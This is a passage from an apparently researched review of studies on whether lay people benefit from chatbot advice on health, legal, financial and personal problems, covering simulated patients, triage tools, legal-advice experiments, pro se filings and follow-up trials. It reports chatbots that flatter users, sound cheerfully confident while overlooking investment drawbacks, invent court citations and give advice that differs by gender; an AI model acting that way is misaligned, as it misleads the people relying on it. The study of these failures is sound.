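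The 0.525 is probably too high. The calculation uses 34.5% as the exact figure for GPT-4o, but that is an upper limit for all three groups. It also counts everyone who named a relevant condition as having seen it in the conversation. If 5 of the 34 people who named one thought of it themselves, then only 29 of the 66 who saw a relevant condition named it, or 44%.

Part of the drop from 95 to 66 comes from a difference in the questions asked rather than from missing information. The researchers asked the model directly for relevant conditions, whereas a user might ask which painkiller to take and get a good answer that names no condition.

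Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition more often than the other two models, but its users named the fewest conditions on average, so mentioning the right condition is not enough for users to identify it.

### What users left out and what the models did with the rest

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the user never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that might have pointed to the diagnosis. With so few transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 70%.

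Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributes the poor results to "how volunteers prompted them". That is partly right, but patients also give doctors incomplete accounts, and doctors learn to ask for the missing details. A person who doesn't know that gallstone pain has a typical location has no reason to mention where it hurts.

The models also mishandled information they did have. In two conversations, a model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency line. Some users corrected such mistakes, such as a participant with a kidney stone case whose symptoms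 Llama 3 had misread.

In the two conversations about a brain haemorrhage that drew opposite advice, one user left out a detail and GPT-4o also made an error. Both users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the one GPT-4o sent to emergency care said that the headache had come on suddenly. The other user's message still justified urgent care, because those three symptoms can mean meningitis.

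Some users narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" Almost any headache could be, so a model can answer truthfully and discuss only stress, without mentioning the dangerous possibilities. A good doctor would also ask follow-up questions about the headache.

### Choosing among the suggestions

The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct. Choosing at random from the conditions the models mentioned would have been correct about 34% of the time, so users' judgement added less than five percentage points.

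The model mentioned nothing correct in roughly three out of ten conversations, so users could not have scored 100%. But a user who always recognised the right suggestion, and named only that one, would have been correct in the other 69% or so.

People had asked for help because they couldn't tell these conditions apart, so it isn't surprising that they chose badly when the chatbot gave them a list. Two users explained their choices by treating the model as if it were a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another had a better method, which was to hold back some information and later test the model's suggestions against it. A diagnosis deserves more trust if it fits a symptom the user hadn't mentioned, but few patients in pain would think to test a diagnosis this way.

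### Why simulated patients miss the problem

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have one language model play the patient while another gives advice. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own cases, instructing GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three chatbots ten times per case, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with under 34.5% for the human participants. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with about 43% for the human participants. The simulated patients also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

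Simulated patients' scores also did little to show which cases people would find hard. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a case, real users of the same chatbot scored only 2 to 3 points higher on level of care. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, which means no relationship. With only ten cases per model, the margins of error are wide and the analysis could have missed a modest relationship. Exam scores were little better as a guide. Models sometimes scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions when their users scored below 20%.

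The difference likely has several causes. The simulated patient had to put the case into everyday language without inventing symptoms, but nothing made it overlook a symptom that seemed unimportant. GPT-4o also keeps its medical knowledge when told it has none, so it can probably still recognise the right diagnosis in a list, a step where people did badly. Ten runs of one model also vary far less than ten people do.

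Developers still rely on simulated patients, and their checks often miss this problem. *ProMed* (2025) gives its simulated patients random personality types, then checks that their answers are relevant to the doctor's questions and consistent with the facts of the case. Simulated patients can easily pass by always answering the question and getting every fact right, which many real patients don't do. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), the same model, GPT-5.2, powers one of the triage assistants, simulates its patient and does the automatic grading, although human raters also assessed 40 cases.

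*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more realistic approach, in which simulated lay users follow patterns from about 11,000 real health conversations and some disclose facts only gradually. The developers train a model on these dialogues, and at some points instruct the assistant to ask for missing information. This approach addresses the right weakness, but only a trial with people can show whether it works for them.

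### Chatbots that ask before they answer

If users leave out important facts, a chatbot can ask for them. The best test of this approach is the Google trial in the Fitbit app, in which Breda and colleagues randomly assigned people with symptoms to one of four chatbot versions that interviewed them or to one that let them lead the conversation. All four interviewing versions produced more accurate lists of possible diagnoses than the user-led version.

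How a chatbot interviews users seems to matter less than whether it interviews them at all. One version asked a fixed set of questions, in no more than six turns, about things like the location, onset and severity of symptoms and what made them better or worse. Another could skip questions that didn't apply, and the other two made up their own. Accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the versions with standard questions and those that made up their own.

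Doctors who read the same conversations, with the chatbot's diagnoses removed, gave less accurate lists of diagnoses than the chatbot did. This suggests that the chatbot used the information well once it had it. It doesn't show that consulting a chatbot is better than consulting a doctor, because these doctors couldn't ask questions of their own.

Interviewing users therefore helps with the facts they leave out, but it may do little to help them choose among the possible diagnoses. Even the best versions had the right diagnosis in their top five only 77.5% of the time, so a person who picked one of them at random would be right 15.5% of the time. People can do better by trusting the top of the list, but the trial didn't measure what they decided.

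It also isn't clear how many people will complete an interview. Of the 40,000 people who enrolled, 13,917 completed a conversation. If the longer interviews put off people with vague or complicated symptoms, the accuracy figures for those who finished would overstate the benefit.

Two of the interviewing versions came from *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier Google paper on a "Wayfinding AI". In the first round of interviews, 8 of 10 people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns to one that answered immediately. One participant compared it to talking to a doctor.

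In the next round, only 1 of 10 people directly answered the chatbot's questions. Its replies had become long, and people skimmed past the questions, which were sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Yet when the researchers asked about length, people tended to say they valued the longer answers. A developer who followed those opinions could end up with a chatbot that people like more but give less information to.

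Sayres and colleagues responded by putting the answer in one column and the questions in another. They had 130 American adults discuss their own health questions with both this version, called the Wayfinding AI, and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order. The Wayfinding AI's first reply contained a specific clarifying question 88% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemini. When people asked about the cause of symptoms, their conversations averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with Gemini.

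Real lay users rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, better tailored to them and more efficient, but showed no clear preference for which of the two they would use next time. The two differed in layout as well as in the questions they asked, so the experiment can't show which difference people liked. The researchers didn't score the accuracy of the advice. They also told participants not to act on it, so the remedy's effect on users' decisions is unknown.

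### Questionnaire or conversation

Older symptom checkers avoid incomplete messages by asking a series of fixed-choice questions. In 2025, Infermedica, which makes such tools, let visitors to its public website choose between a questionnaire and a chatbot. Both used the same program to estimate which of more than 900 diseases fitted the answers, select the next question and recommend a level of care. The company's staff report the results of 116,890 completed sessions in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent Across Two Generations* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026).

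| | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Finished after starting | 54% | 73% |
| Median time | 8 min 21 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Median symptoms and risk factors recorded | 36 | 32 |
| Answered a survey about what they would do next | 31.2% | 5.9% |
| Meant to follow advice to care for themselves | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Meant to follow advice to go to an emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Meant to follow advice to call an ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |

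The chatbot collected four more findings per person than the questionnaire, but this gain is less impressive than it looks. Only the chatbot asked an open question about recent changes in the user's life, which probably explains why it recorded a stressful event for 13.3% of users, compared with 1.0% for the questionnaire. Some of the additional findings may also be wrong. In the company's preliminary checks, 73% of the medical terms the software extracted from users' messages were correct.

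But 19 fewer people in every 100 who started the chatbot got any recommendation. Four extra findings probably don't make up for that, unless the people who gave up had little wrong with them.

The figures on emergencies are more worrying. About three-quarters of the chatbot users who were told to go to an emergency room, and nine-tenths of the questionnaire users, did not say they would follow that advice. Correct advice can therefore fail even when the user has read a single clear recommendation. But some of these people may have planned to call a doctor first, and others may have been right to ignore an overcautious tool, since no clinician reviewed the cases.

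The evidence that the chatbot was better at persuading people is weak. Users chose their own tool, and chatbot users were five times as likely to answer the survey, so the two groups of respondents could differ in many ways. Stated intentions are also a poor substitute for decisions, and the Infermedica comparison, despite including many lay users with real symptoms, didn't record what they did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider research, found that other studies also rely on what people say they would do.

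### Flowcharts and one clear next step

A chatbot can also follow a chart that doctors have already approved. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a system built around 100 charts from an American Medical Association guide. The software uses the user's age, sex and opening complaint to choose a chart, such as the one for abdominal pain in adults. A language model rewords the chart's yes-or-no questions in conversational language and interprets the replies. Each answer leads to the next question, until the chart reaches an action such as self-care, an appointment or emergency care.

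The system picked the right chart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening complaints and handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably. The second figure is per reply, so errors accumulate over a consultation. If a chart takes six questions and errors are independent, the chance of picking the right chart and handling all six replies acceptably is 0.8466 × 0.991⁶, or about 80%. The larger risk is picking the wrong chart at the start, which happened most often when complaints overlapped, as with chest pain and shortness of breath.

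Language models wrote every complaint and reply. The system chose the right chart for 90.6% of the complaints that GPT-4o wrote, but only 79.6% of those from a small Gemini model. Given this 11-point gap, accuracy could easily fall further with real patients.

Consultations may also break down when users give vague replies. TriageMD was designed to stay on the same question when a reply was unclear, and it did so for about 76% of deliberately vague replies that leaned towards yes or no. Staying on the question is safer than guessing, but a user who has already said "sort of" twice may give up.

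Rule-based triage without a language model has had some testing on real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes four such studies, none of which tested a tool that processes natural language. The Dutch study had 4,456 participants, but the researchers could check the app's advice against a telephone nurse's for only 126 of them. There are no results for TriageMD on lay users' ratings or decisions.

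A flowchart also gives the user one clear next action instead of a list of possible diagnoses. In the Berlin trial, people chose better after reading the symptom checker Ada's result but not after reading ChatGPT's answer. This is the closest evidence that a clear next action changes decisions, but Ada's advice also differed in other ways, so clarity may not explain the result. In CARE-BENCH, models communicated the right action more often when told to be brief and action-oriented, but no lay user read the replies.

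A direct test of whether it helps to recommend a single action would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give people the same recommendation with and without a list of possible causes. They could also make some of the recommendations wrong, because a clear instruction may make people more likely to follow advice whether it is good or bad.

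## Legal and financial advice: willingness to act, quality and results

Researchers have studied lay users' legal and financial questions far less than their medical ones. The best-known legal study measured whether people would act on a chatbot's advice, but not whether the advice was right. A few finance experiments have recorded people's choices, but most used invented investors or hypothetical money.

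### Three experiments on legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with people living in the UK. They wrote 18 legal questions based on the kind people post on Reddit, six each on traffic, planning and property law. ChatGPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the six in their own field. The lawyers worked unpaid, and one was a co-author of the paper, but none of them saw ChatGPT's answers. The researchers asked for short answers and cut passages where a lawyer had restated the facts of the case.

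Each participant read nine answers by ChatGPT and nine by lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each one. In the first experiment, only half the participants were told who had written each answer. The second experiment used new participants, and none of them were told.

| Average willingness to act | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
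|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | +0.49 |
| Experiment 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | +0.12 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | +0.26 |

When people didn't know the source, they were significantly more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice. The gap was small in points but fairly consistent across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment and 64% in the second gave ChatGPT's advice the higher average rating.

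When the source was shown, willingness to act did not differ significantly between ChatGPT's advice and the lawyers'. Willingness to act on ChatGPT's advice didn't fall, but willingness to act on the lawyers' advice rose from 6.74 to 7.30. By contrast, an AI label lowered ratings in the medical experiments by Reis and colleagues. The evidence that the labels changed the gap between ChatGPT and the lawyers is weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the labels changed it as if they didn't.

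In the third experiment, 110 new participants guessed whether a lawyer or ChatGPT had written each answer. Given one answer of each kind, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to be from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some people in the hidden-source groups may therefore have suspected which answers came from ChatGPT and still been more willing to act on them.

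### Shorter answers in harder prose

Length can't easily explain this preference, because ChatGPT's answers averaged 124 words and the lawyers' 170. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read. Schneiders and colleagues measured this with the Lix score, which adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. ChatGPT's answers averaged 72 and the lawyers' 57, on a scale where 50 is difficult and 60 is very difficult.

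The researchers suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this. How confident the advice sounded is at least as plausible an explanation. When a tenant asked whether his landlord could evict him over a dog the landlord had verbally agreed to, the lawyer set out an argument but warned that it was "a hard argument to make". ChatGPT listed relevant laws and recommended a housing charity. A reader who wants to know what to do may find the lawyer's candour discouraging.

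The statistics show that other people would probably respond the same way to these 36 texts. But the study included only three lawyers, so it can't show that people prefer ChatGPT's advice to lawyers' advice in general.

The larger limitation is that the researchers did not check whether the advice was accurate. If ChatGPT's answers were better, participants were right to prefer them. The experiments therefore show that lay people can be more willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice than on a lawyer's, but not that they prefer worse advice.

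One question shows why the missing accuracy check could matter. A homeowner was building a metal fence when the council refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on colour or material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas and listed buildings. If the lawyer is right and no special case applies, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build, and would probably never learn that the advice was wrong.

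### Why legal answers are hard to score

The correct legal answer can differ between London and Glasgow, whereas a bleed around the brain needs the same urgent care in both. Participants in the experiments only had to live in the UK, and the questions referred to "UK law". But Scotland has its own planning and housing legislation, so some of the advice would be wrong for a Scottish reader even if it described English law accurately.

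*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of public legal tools should check whether the tools prevent predictable user mistakes, such as missing a deadline, filing in the wrong place or relying on another jurisdiction's law. An answer can state the law correctly and still fail this test if it leaves out that the user has five days to reply.

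Lay users also leave out important facts, as they do in medicine. In *LexPilot* (2026), a test of legal chatbots in China, 16 undergraduates read the facts of real civil cases for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, and the eight others included 68.1%, although their messages were almost as long. The groups were too small for the exact figures to mean much, and the law students may simply have remembered legal facts better. A tenant in a real dispute knows the facts but may not realise that a detail such as the date on a letter matters.

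Other people's reactions also affect whether legal advice works. A landlord who receives a demand to return a deposit can pay, ignore it or make a counterclaim for damage, so the same letter might lead to a quick refund for one tenant and a year in court for another. Experts can judge whether the letter was sensible when the tenant sent it, but they can't decide on the correct result in advance, as doctors can for a written medical case.

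*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) notes that evaluations have concentrated on capabilities such as passing the bar exam, which is much simpler than advising a client. At least one developer, Anthropic, has become more willing to let its chatbot give legal advice. In its published principles in 2023, Anthropic told the chatbot to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. The 2026 version compares the chatbot to a brilliant friend with a lawyer's knowledge. The same paper says that chatbots that apply the law to a user's own situation break the rules against practising law without a licence in most US states.

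### More people in court without lawyers

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before he and his son used AI to sue four universities that had rejected the son. He accuses them of racial discrimination. Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes him calling AI "a game changer" for people like him, and reports that he has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. He praised AI well before any final result. Because he had failed to find a lawyer, his use of AI should be compared with suing unaided or not suing at all.

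*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that self-represented cases rose from a long-run average of 11% of US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases, to 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. Law360 reports that outcomes for self-represented litigants changed little after AI tools became common. The share of their cases that judges dismissed rose from about 60% to 63%, the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and they won fewer than 1% in both periods.

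*Artificial Access to Justice* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026; also circulated as *The New Pro Se*) compared individual complaints in civil rights cases and in a category called "other statutory". Court records don't show who used AI, so Cohen-Sasson flagged complaints with wording typical of AI. The comparison below covers only complaints that weren't written on a court's standard form.

| Result | AI-flagged complaints | Other complaints |
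|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39% |
| Plaintiff won | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more professional because they cited more legal authorities, but they did worse. The win rates are far above Shah and Levy's figure of under 1%, probably because the two studies cover different cases or define a win differently.

These figures don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. Cohen-Sasson thinks the effort of drafting a complaint used to discourage people with weak claims, and that AI removes this obstacle. Suppose 140 people use AI to sue. One hundred would have sued anyway, and judges dismiss 53.6% of their cases, the same rate as for people without AI. The other 40 have weak claims they wouldn't otherwise have filed, and judges dismiss 80% of those. The overall dismissal rate is (53.6 + 32) / 140, or 61.1%, which matches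 the study's figure even though AI made no case worse. Those 40 people may still have made a poor decision, since suing over a weak claim takes time and money.

It isn't certain that AI caused the rise in lawsuits either. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that no one has shown that AI leads to lawsuits that people wouldn't otherwise have filed. He noted that self-represented filings also rose around the Great Recession, and that consumer debt and defaults have risen recently. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints through AI-detection software, which found AI-written text in 0.1% of those from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. This is good evidence that litigants use AI to write complaints, but many of them might have sued without it.

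### Invented citations and missing trials

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and people without lawyers have cited them in their filings. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*, several federal judges now require people without lawyers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their citations are accurate. Some courts have banned generative AI in filings.

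Incidents like these prove that a particular harm happens, but counting them doesn't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many people filed AI-written documents without a problem. Counts also overrepresent mistakes that courts can detect. A judge can find that a cited case doesn't exist, but has no way to know about a tenant who moved out because a chatbot wrongly said there was no defence.

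No known randomised trial has tested whether chatbots help people with legal problems, and no known trial has linked lay users' approval of legal advice to a legal result. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues more broadly that there is little evidence that technology meant to help people with legal problems does so.

Field studies mostly examine what people ask. In 2023, Frank Bold, a Czech group that provides legal help, opened a GPT-4 assistant to the public, and *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analyses users' questions but not what happened to the users afterwards. JUSTICE collected conversations from 77 of the chatbot users in its survey and plans follow-up interviews. It will be hard to tell what difference the chatbot made, because only 6% of these users relied on it alone. They used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for other people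 with disputes.

The trial that comes closest to filling this gap is in the Los Angeles eviction court, though it doesn't involve a chatbot. Stanford's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) describes a randomised trial of redesigned notices, text-message reminders and free online access to court documents. Bernal and Caspi registered what appears to be the same trial in *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (2026), and plan to measure how many tenants file an answer, lose by default, find a lawyer, have their case dismissed or receive an eviction order. In 2023, more than half of tenants in these cases never filed an answer, so a tool that only got people to respond in time could make a big difference. The Stanford team will next test AI tools with the court, including one that refers people to legal help.

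### Investors and the cheerful adviser

The right financial choice depends on what a person wants. A portfolio that suits someone saving for thirty years could be a bad choice for someone buying a house next spring. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) therefore invented three investors with known preferences, such as steady dividends or undervalued companies. They recruited 64 people at a university and analysed results from 60.

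Each participant played one of the investors. A chatbot running on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, first asked about their preferences, then discussed four stocks with them. The participant then ranked the stocks, and the researchers used Spearman's rho to compare this ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. Rho is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. With four stocks and no ties, rho = 1 − D/10, where D is the sum of the squared differences in position. A participant who swaps only the expert's top two stocks has a D of 2 and scores 0.8.

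One group of 29 people tried two advisers, a basic one and one that had been given the preferences they had described. A separate group of 31 tried two personalised advisers, one instructed to be extroverted and agreeable, the other to be conscientious and more reserved.

| Adviser | Match with the expert's ranking | Intention to use (1 to 7) | Overall satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.11 | 5.31 | 5.35 |
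| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.48 | 5.69 |
| Personalised, extroverted | 0.12 | 5.46 | 5.58 |
| Personalised, conscientious | 0.26 | 4.89 | 5.27 |

Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser than the conscientious one, although their rankings after talking to it were further from the expert's. The difference in overall satisfaction could easily be due to chance. People whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well also had more emotional trust in the extroverted adviser.

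Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people preferred the adviser that gave worse advice. The preference for using the extroverted adviser is fairly solid, but its worse effect on decisions is uncertain because the paper reports no statistical test of the difference between 0.12 and 0.26. Random rankings of four stocks have a standard deviation of about 0.58. If participants' scores varied that much, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.29, twice the difference itself. If confirmed, the result would be strong evidence that people can rate worse advice more highly.

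Other signs also suggest that the extroverted adviser gave worse advice. It used more positive words and expressed less uncertainty, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that it tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the stocks. A cheerful adviser could easily mislead an investor this way without stating anything false.

The results also depended heavily on whether the chatbot learned what the user wanted. The personalised adviser's users scored 0.48 when it had correctly recorded more than half of an investor's preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't, which means that their rankings then tended to run against the expert's. These groups weren't randomly assigned, and people who explained their preferences clearly may also have been better at ranking stocks. The chatbot did especially badly with the risk-taking investor, recording 53% of the preferences on average, against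 89% for a human adviser. Some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and the chatbot sometimes made up preferences.

### Correcting a belief or strengthening it

*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could correct financial beliefs that are wrong whatever a person's goals. In one of its three experiments, participants with a financial misconception either talked to a chatbot instructed to correct it, discussed it with a chatbot that had no such instructions, wrote down their reasons for believing it, or did an unrelated task.

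The correcting chatbot reduced belief in the misconception by 49 points compared with the unrelated task, on a scale from −100 to 100. Discussing the misconception with the undirected chatbot made no significant difference on average. However, 27.6% of participants who did this moved at least five points further towards what they already believed, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task.

One reason may be that the model's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT-4o whether it agreed with common misconceptions, its answers sometimes ranged from agreement to disagreement on the same statement. Newer models may be more consistent. Most people who use a chatbot for financial advice don't instruct it to correct them, so the version without that instruction is probably closer to ordinary use.

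Favourable opinions of a chatbot went with better results in this case. In another of the experiments, people who found the correcting chatbot more credible changed their minds more, and the effect was still there 10 days later. But the chatbot had been told which belief was wrong, and the same trust would presumably make a mistaken chatbot more persuasive. Ross and colleagues measured beliefs, not what people did with their money, and someone who no longer believes they should sell in a crash can still panic and sell when one comes.

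### Sound general advice, followed halfway

The content of the advice may be fairly good now. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for help with spending, saving and investing, gave the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year. They compared the results with life cycle theory, roughly the idea that people should save while they earn well so that they can keep their spending steady later.

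The advice would bring most people closer to the theory than they are now. Nearly all the simulated people had savings of more than $10,000 by age 30 and owned shares, mostly through diversified funds. But GPT-5.2 recommended sharp spending cuts after a job loss, even when people had enough savings to avoid them, and it recommended too little spending in retirement. Tests with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

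The quality of the advice also differed by gender. In simulations, requests from men led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests from women, partly because GPT-5.2 recommended that men hold more shares. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended diversified shareholdings came from what men and women wrote. The other third appeared when the researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests. A woman who sees only her own answer cannot notice this and may rate it just as highly.

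The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice completely, which real people don't do. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could change their allocation. GPT-4 Turbo had produced the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o the safer one from the same information.

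Choi and colleagues measured the advice's influence by placing every final portfolio on a scale where the safer recommendation was 0 and the riskier one was 1. The gap between the two groups' averages would have been 1 if everyone had copied the advice and about 0 if everyone had ignored it. It was 0.37. Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, but only about halfway. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

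People took more or less risk depending on which recommendation they saw, but their portfolios' Sharpe ratios did not detectably differ. A Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns fluctuate. The choice of model could therefore make a person's retirement noticeably riskier without improving the return relative to the risk.

Everyone in the Korean experiment received AI advice, so it can't show whether they would have chosen better or worse without it. Choi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Yang and colleagues in which savings-bank customers received AI advice before making investment decisions, but the advice came from a system built for that task rather than a general chatbot. They also cite Rossi and Utkus, who found that robo-advisers, automated services that build or manage portfolios, improved diversification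 and returns relative to risk. Like the Berlin trial's findings on a symptom checker, these findings concern specialised tools and may not carry over to a chatbot that answers whatever the user thinks to ask.

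## What people do with the advice and how they fare later

The Korean employees who moved halfway towards an AI's recommendation were dividing a hypothetical pension. Advice about a real pension helps or harms people only if they act on it and the action makes a difference.

A user who intends to see a doctor within the week may find no free appointment, lose their nerve or wake up feeling better. Another may ask for a pay rise as advised and get one that the boss had already approved. Users who rate the advice at the end of the chat do so before any of this happens, so their ratings can only reflect what they expect.

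Even a high rate of following advice can go with a small benefit. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a problem and 75 later say they followed its advice. If 50 of them would have done the same thing anyway, the advice changed what 25 people did. If the change helped 15 of them and hurt the other 10, the net gain is 5 people in 100:

net benefit = share whose actions changed × (share of those helped − share of those hurt) = 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.05

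A survey can find the 75. Finding the 25, or the final 5, takes a control group.

### A trial that went back to people weeks later

The best evidence on both steps comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recruited 2,302 UK adults through Prolific in July 2025. Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o. A randomly chosen control group, about a ninth of the sample, talked to it about hobbies or interests instead.

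About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. They reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice and repeated a set of well-being questionnaires, which the researchers combined into one score.

| Result | Personal advice compared with hobby chat | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed advice (75.6% against 59.5%) | +16 points | +10 to +22 |
| Well-being straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
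| Well-being two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to +0.04 |

In the control group, 59.5% of people said they had followed GPT-4o's suggestions about hobbies. This doesn't measure how many people would have dealt with a personal problem in the same way without a chatbot, so the trial can't show how many of the 75.6% did something they wouldn't have done anyway.

The 75.6% also rests on what people told researchers who were paying them, and nobody checked their answers. A 20-minute chat can contain a dozen suggestions, and a person who tried one of them could presumably answer yes. The paper's rates by topic are lower, at 73.0% for health, 70.5% for relationships and 64.8% for careers. These can't average to 75.6%, so the overall rate is probably based on a different set of people. It may leave out those who didn't recall getting any advice.

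### Which ratings predicted action

Participants rated the advice straight after the chat and later said what they had done. Their stated intention to follow the advice strongly predicted whether they reported following it. They were also somewhat more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. Their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not detectably improve the prediction.

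Perceived value may still matter, because the analysis included all the ratings together. If people form an intention partly because the advice seems valuable, the intention rating already reflects that. But a developer who wants to know whether users will act would probably learn more by asking "Do you plan to do this?" than by asking whether the answer was good.

Overall sycophancy, as scored by a language model, had no clear link with whether people followed the advice. When the researchers split the score into its parts, they found that people had followed advice more often after chats with more flattery. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, so the link with flattery would need to be tested in an experiment before anyone could rely on it. The evidence on personalisation is firmer because the researchers chose at random who got personalised advice. Giving GPT-4o participants'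 details and questionnaire answers raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people didn't become more careful when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% when the advice was high-stakes. That would be alarming if the advice were bad, but if a chatbot tells someone with a severe problem to see a doctor, the concern is the 38% who don't. People also don't follow everything a chatbot tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications.

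### Why followers felt better in both groups

Well-being rose briefly after the conversations, then returned to roughly its starting level. It rose less for people who had discussed a problem than for those who had discussed a hobby, and the claim in the paper's abstract that personal advice "temporarily reduced" well-being refers to this difference. By the follow-up, the two groups were level. The interval rules out a benefit of more than about 0.04, which is tiny if the score is in standard deviations, as such scores usually are.

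Without the hobby group, the same data would have suggested that the personal advice helped. Among people who got personal advice, well-being improved by 0.11 more for those who followed it than for those who didn't. Followers also scored about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether the advice had made them feel better. A company that surveyed only its own users would find this pattern and could sincerely conclude that its advice works.

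But people who followed the hobby advice had the same one-point advantage, and their well-being improved by 0.17 more than it did for people who ignored it. The gain therefore didn't depend on having advice about the problem. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The researchers also looked for harm that might not show up in the averages. On short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, about 6–8% of people got noticeably worse or crossed the threshold for a possible disorder. The rates were similar whichever conversation people had. Every group used a chatbot, so this comparison can't show whether using one affected anyone.

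### What the well-being result leaves open

The trial found no lasting gain in how people felt after one conversation, but this doesn't show that the advice did them no good. General well-being is a reasonable way to judge advice about a strained friendship, but it can miss the benefits of advice about health or work. A person who gets a suspicious mole checked because a chatbot said to may benefit greatly and still feel no happier two weeks later, and a career change can take a year.

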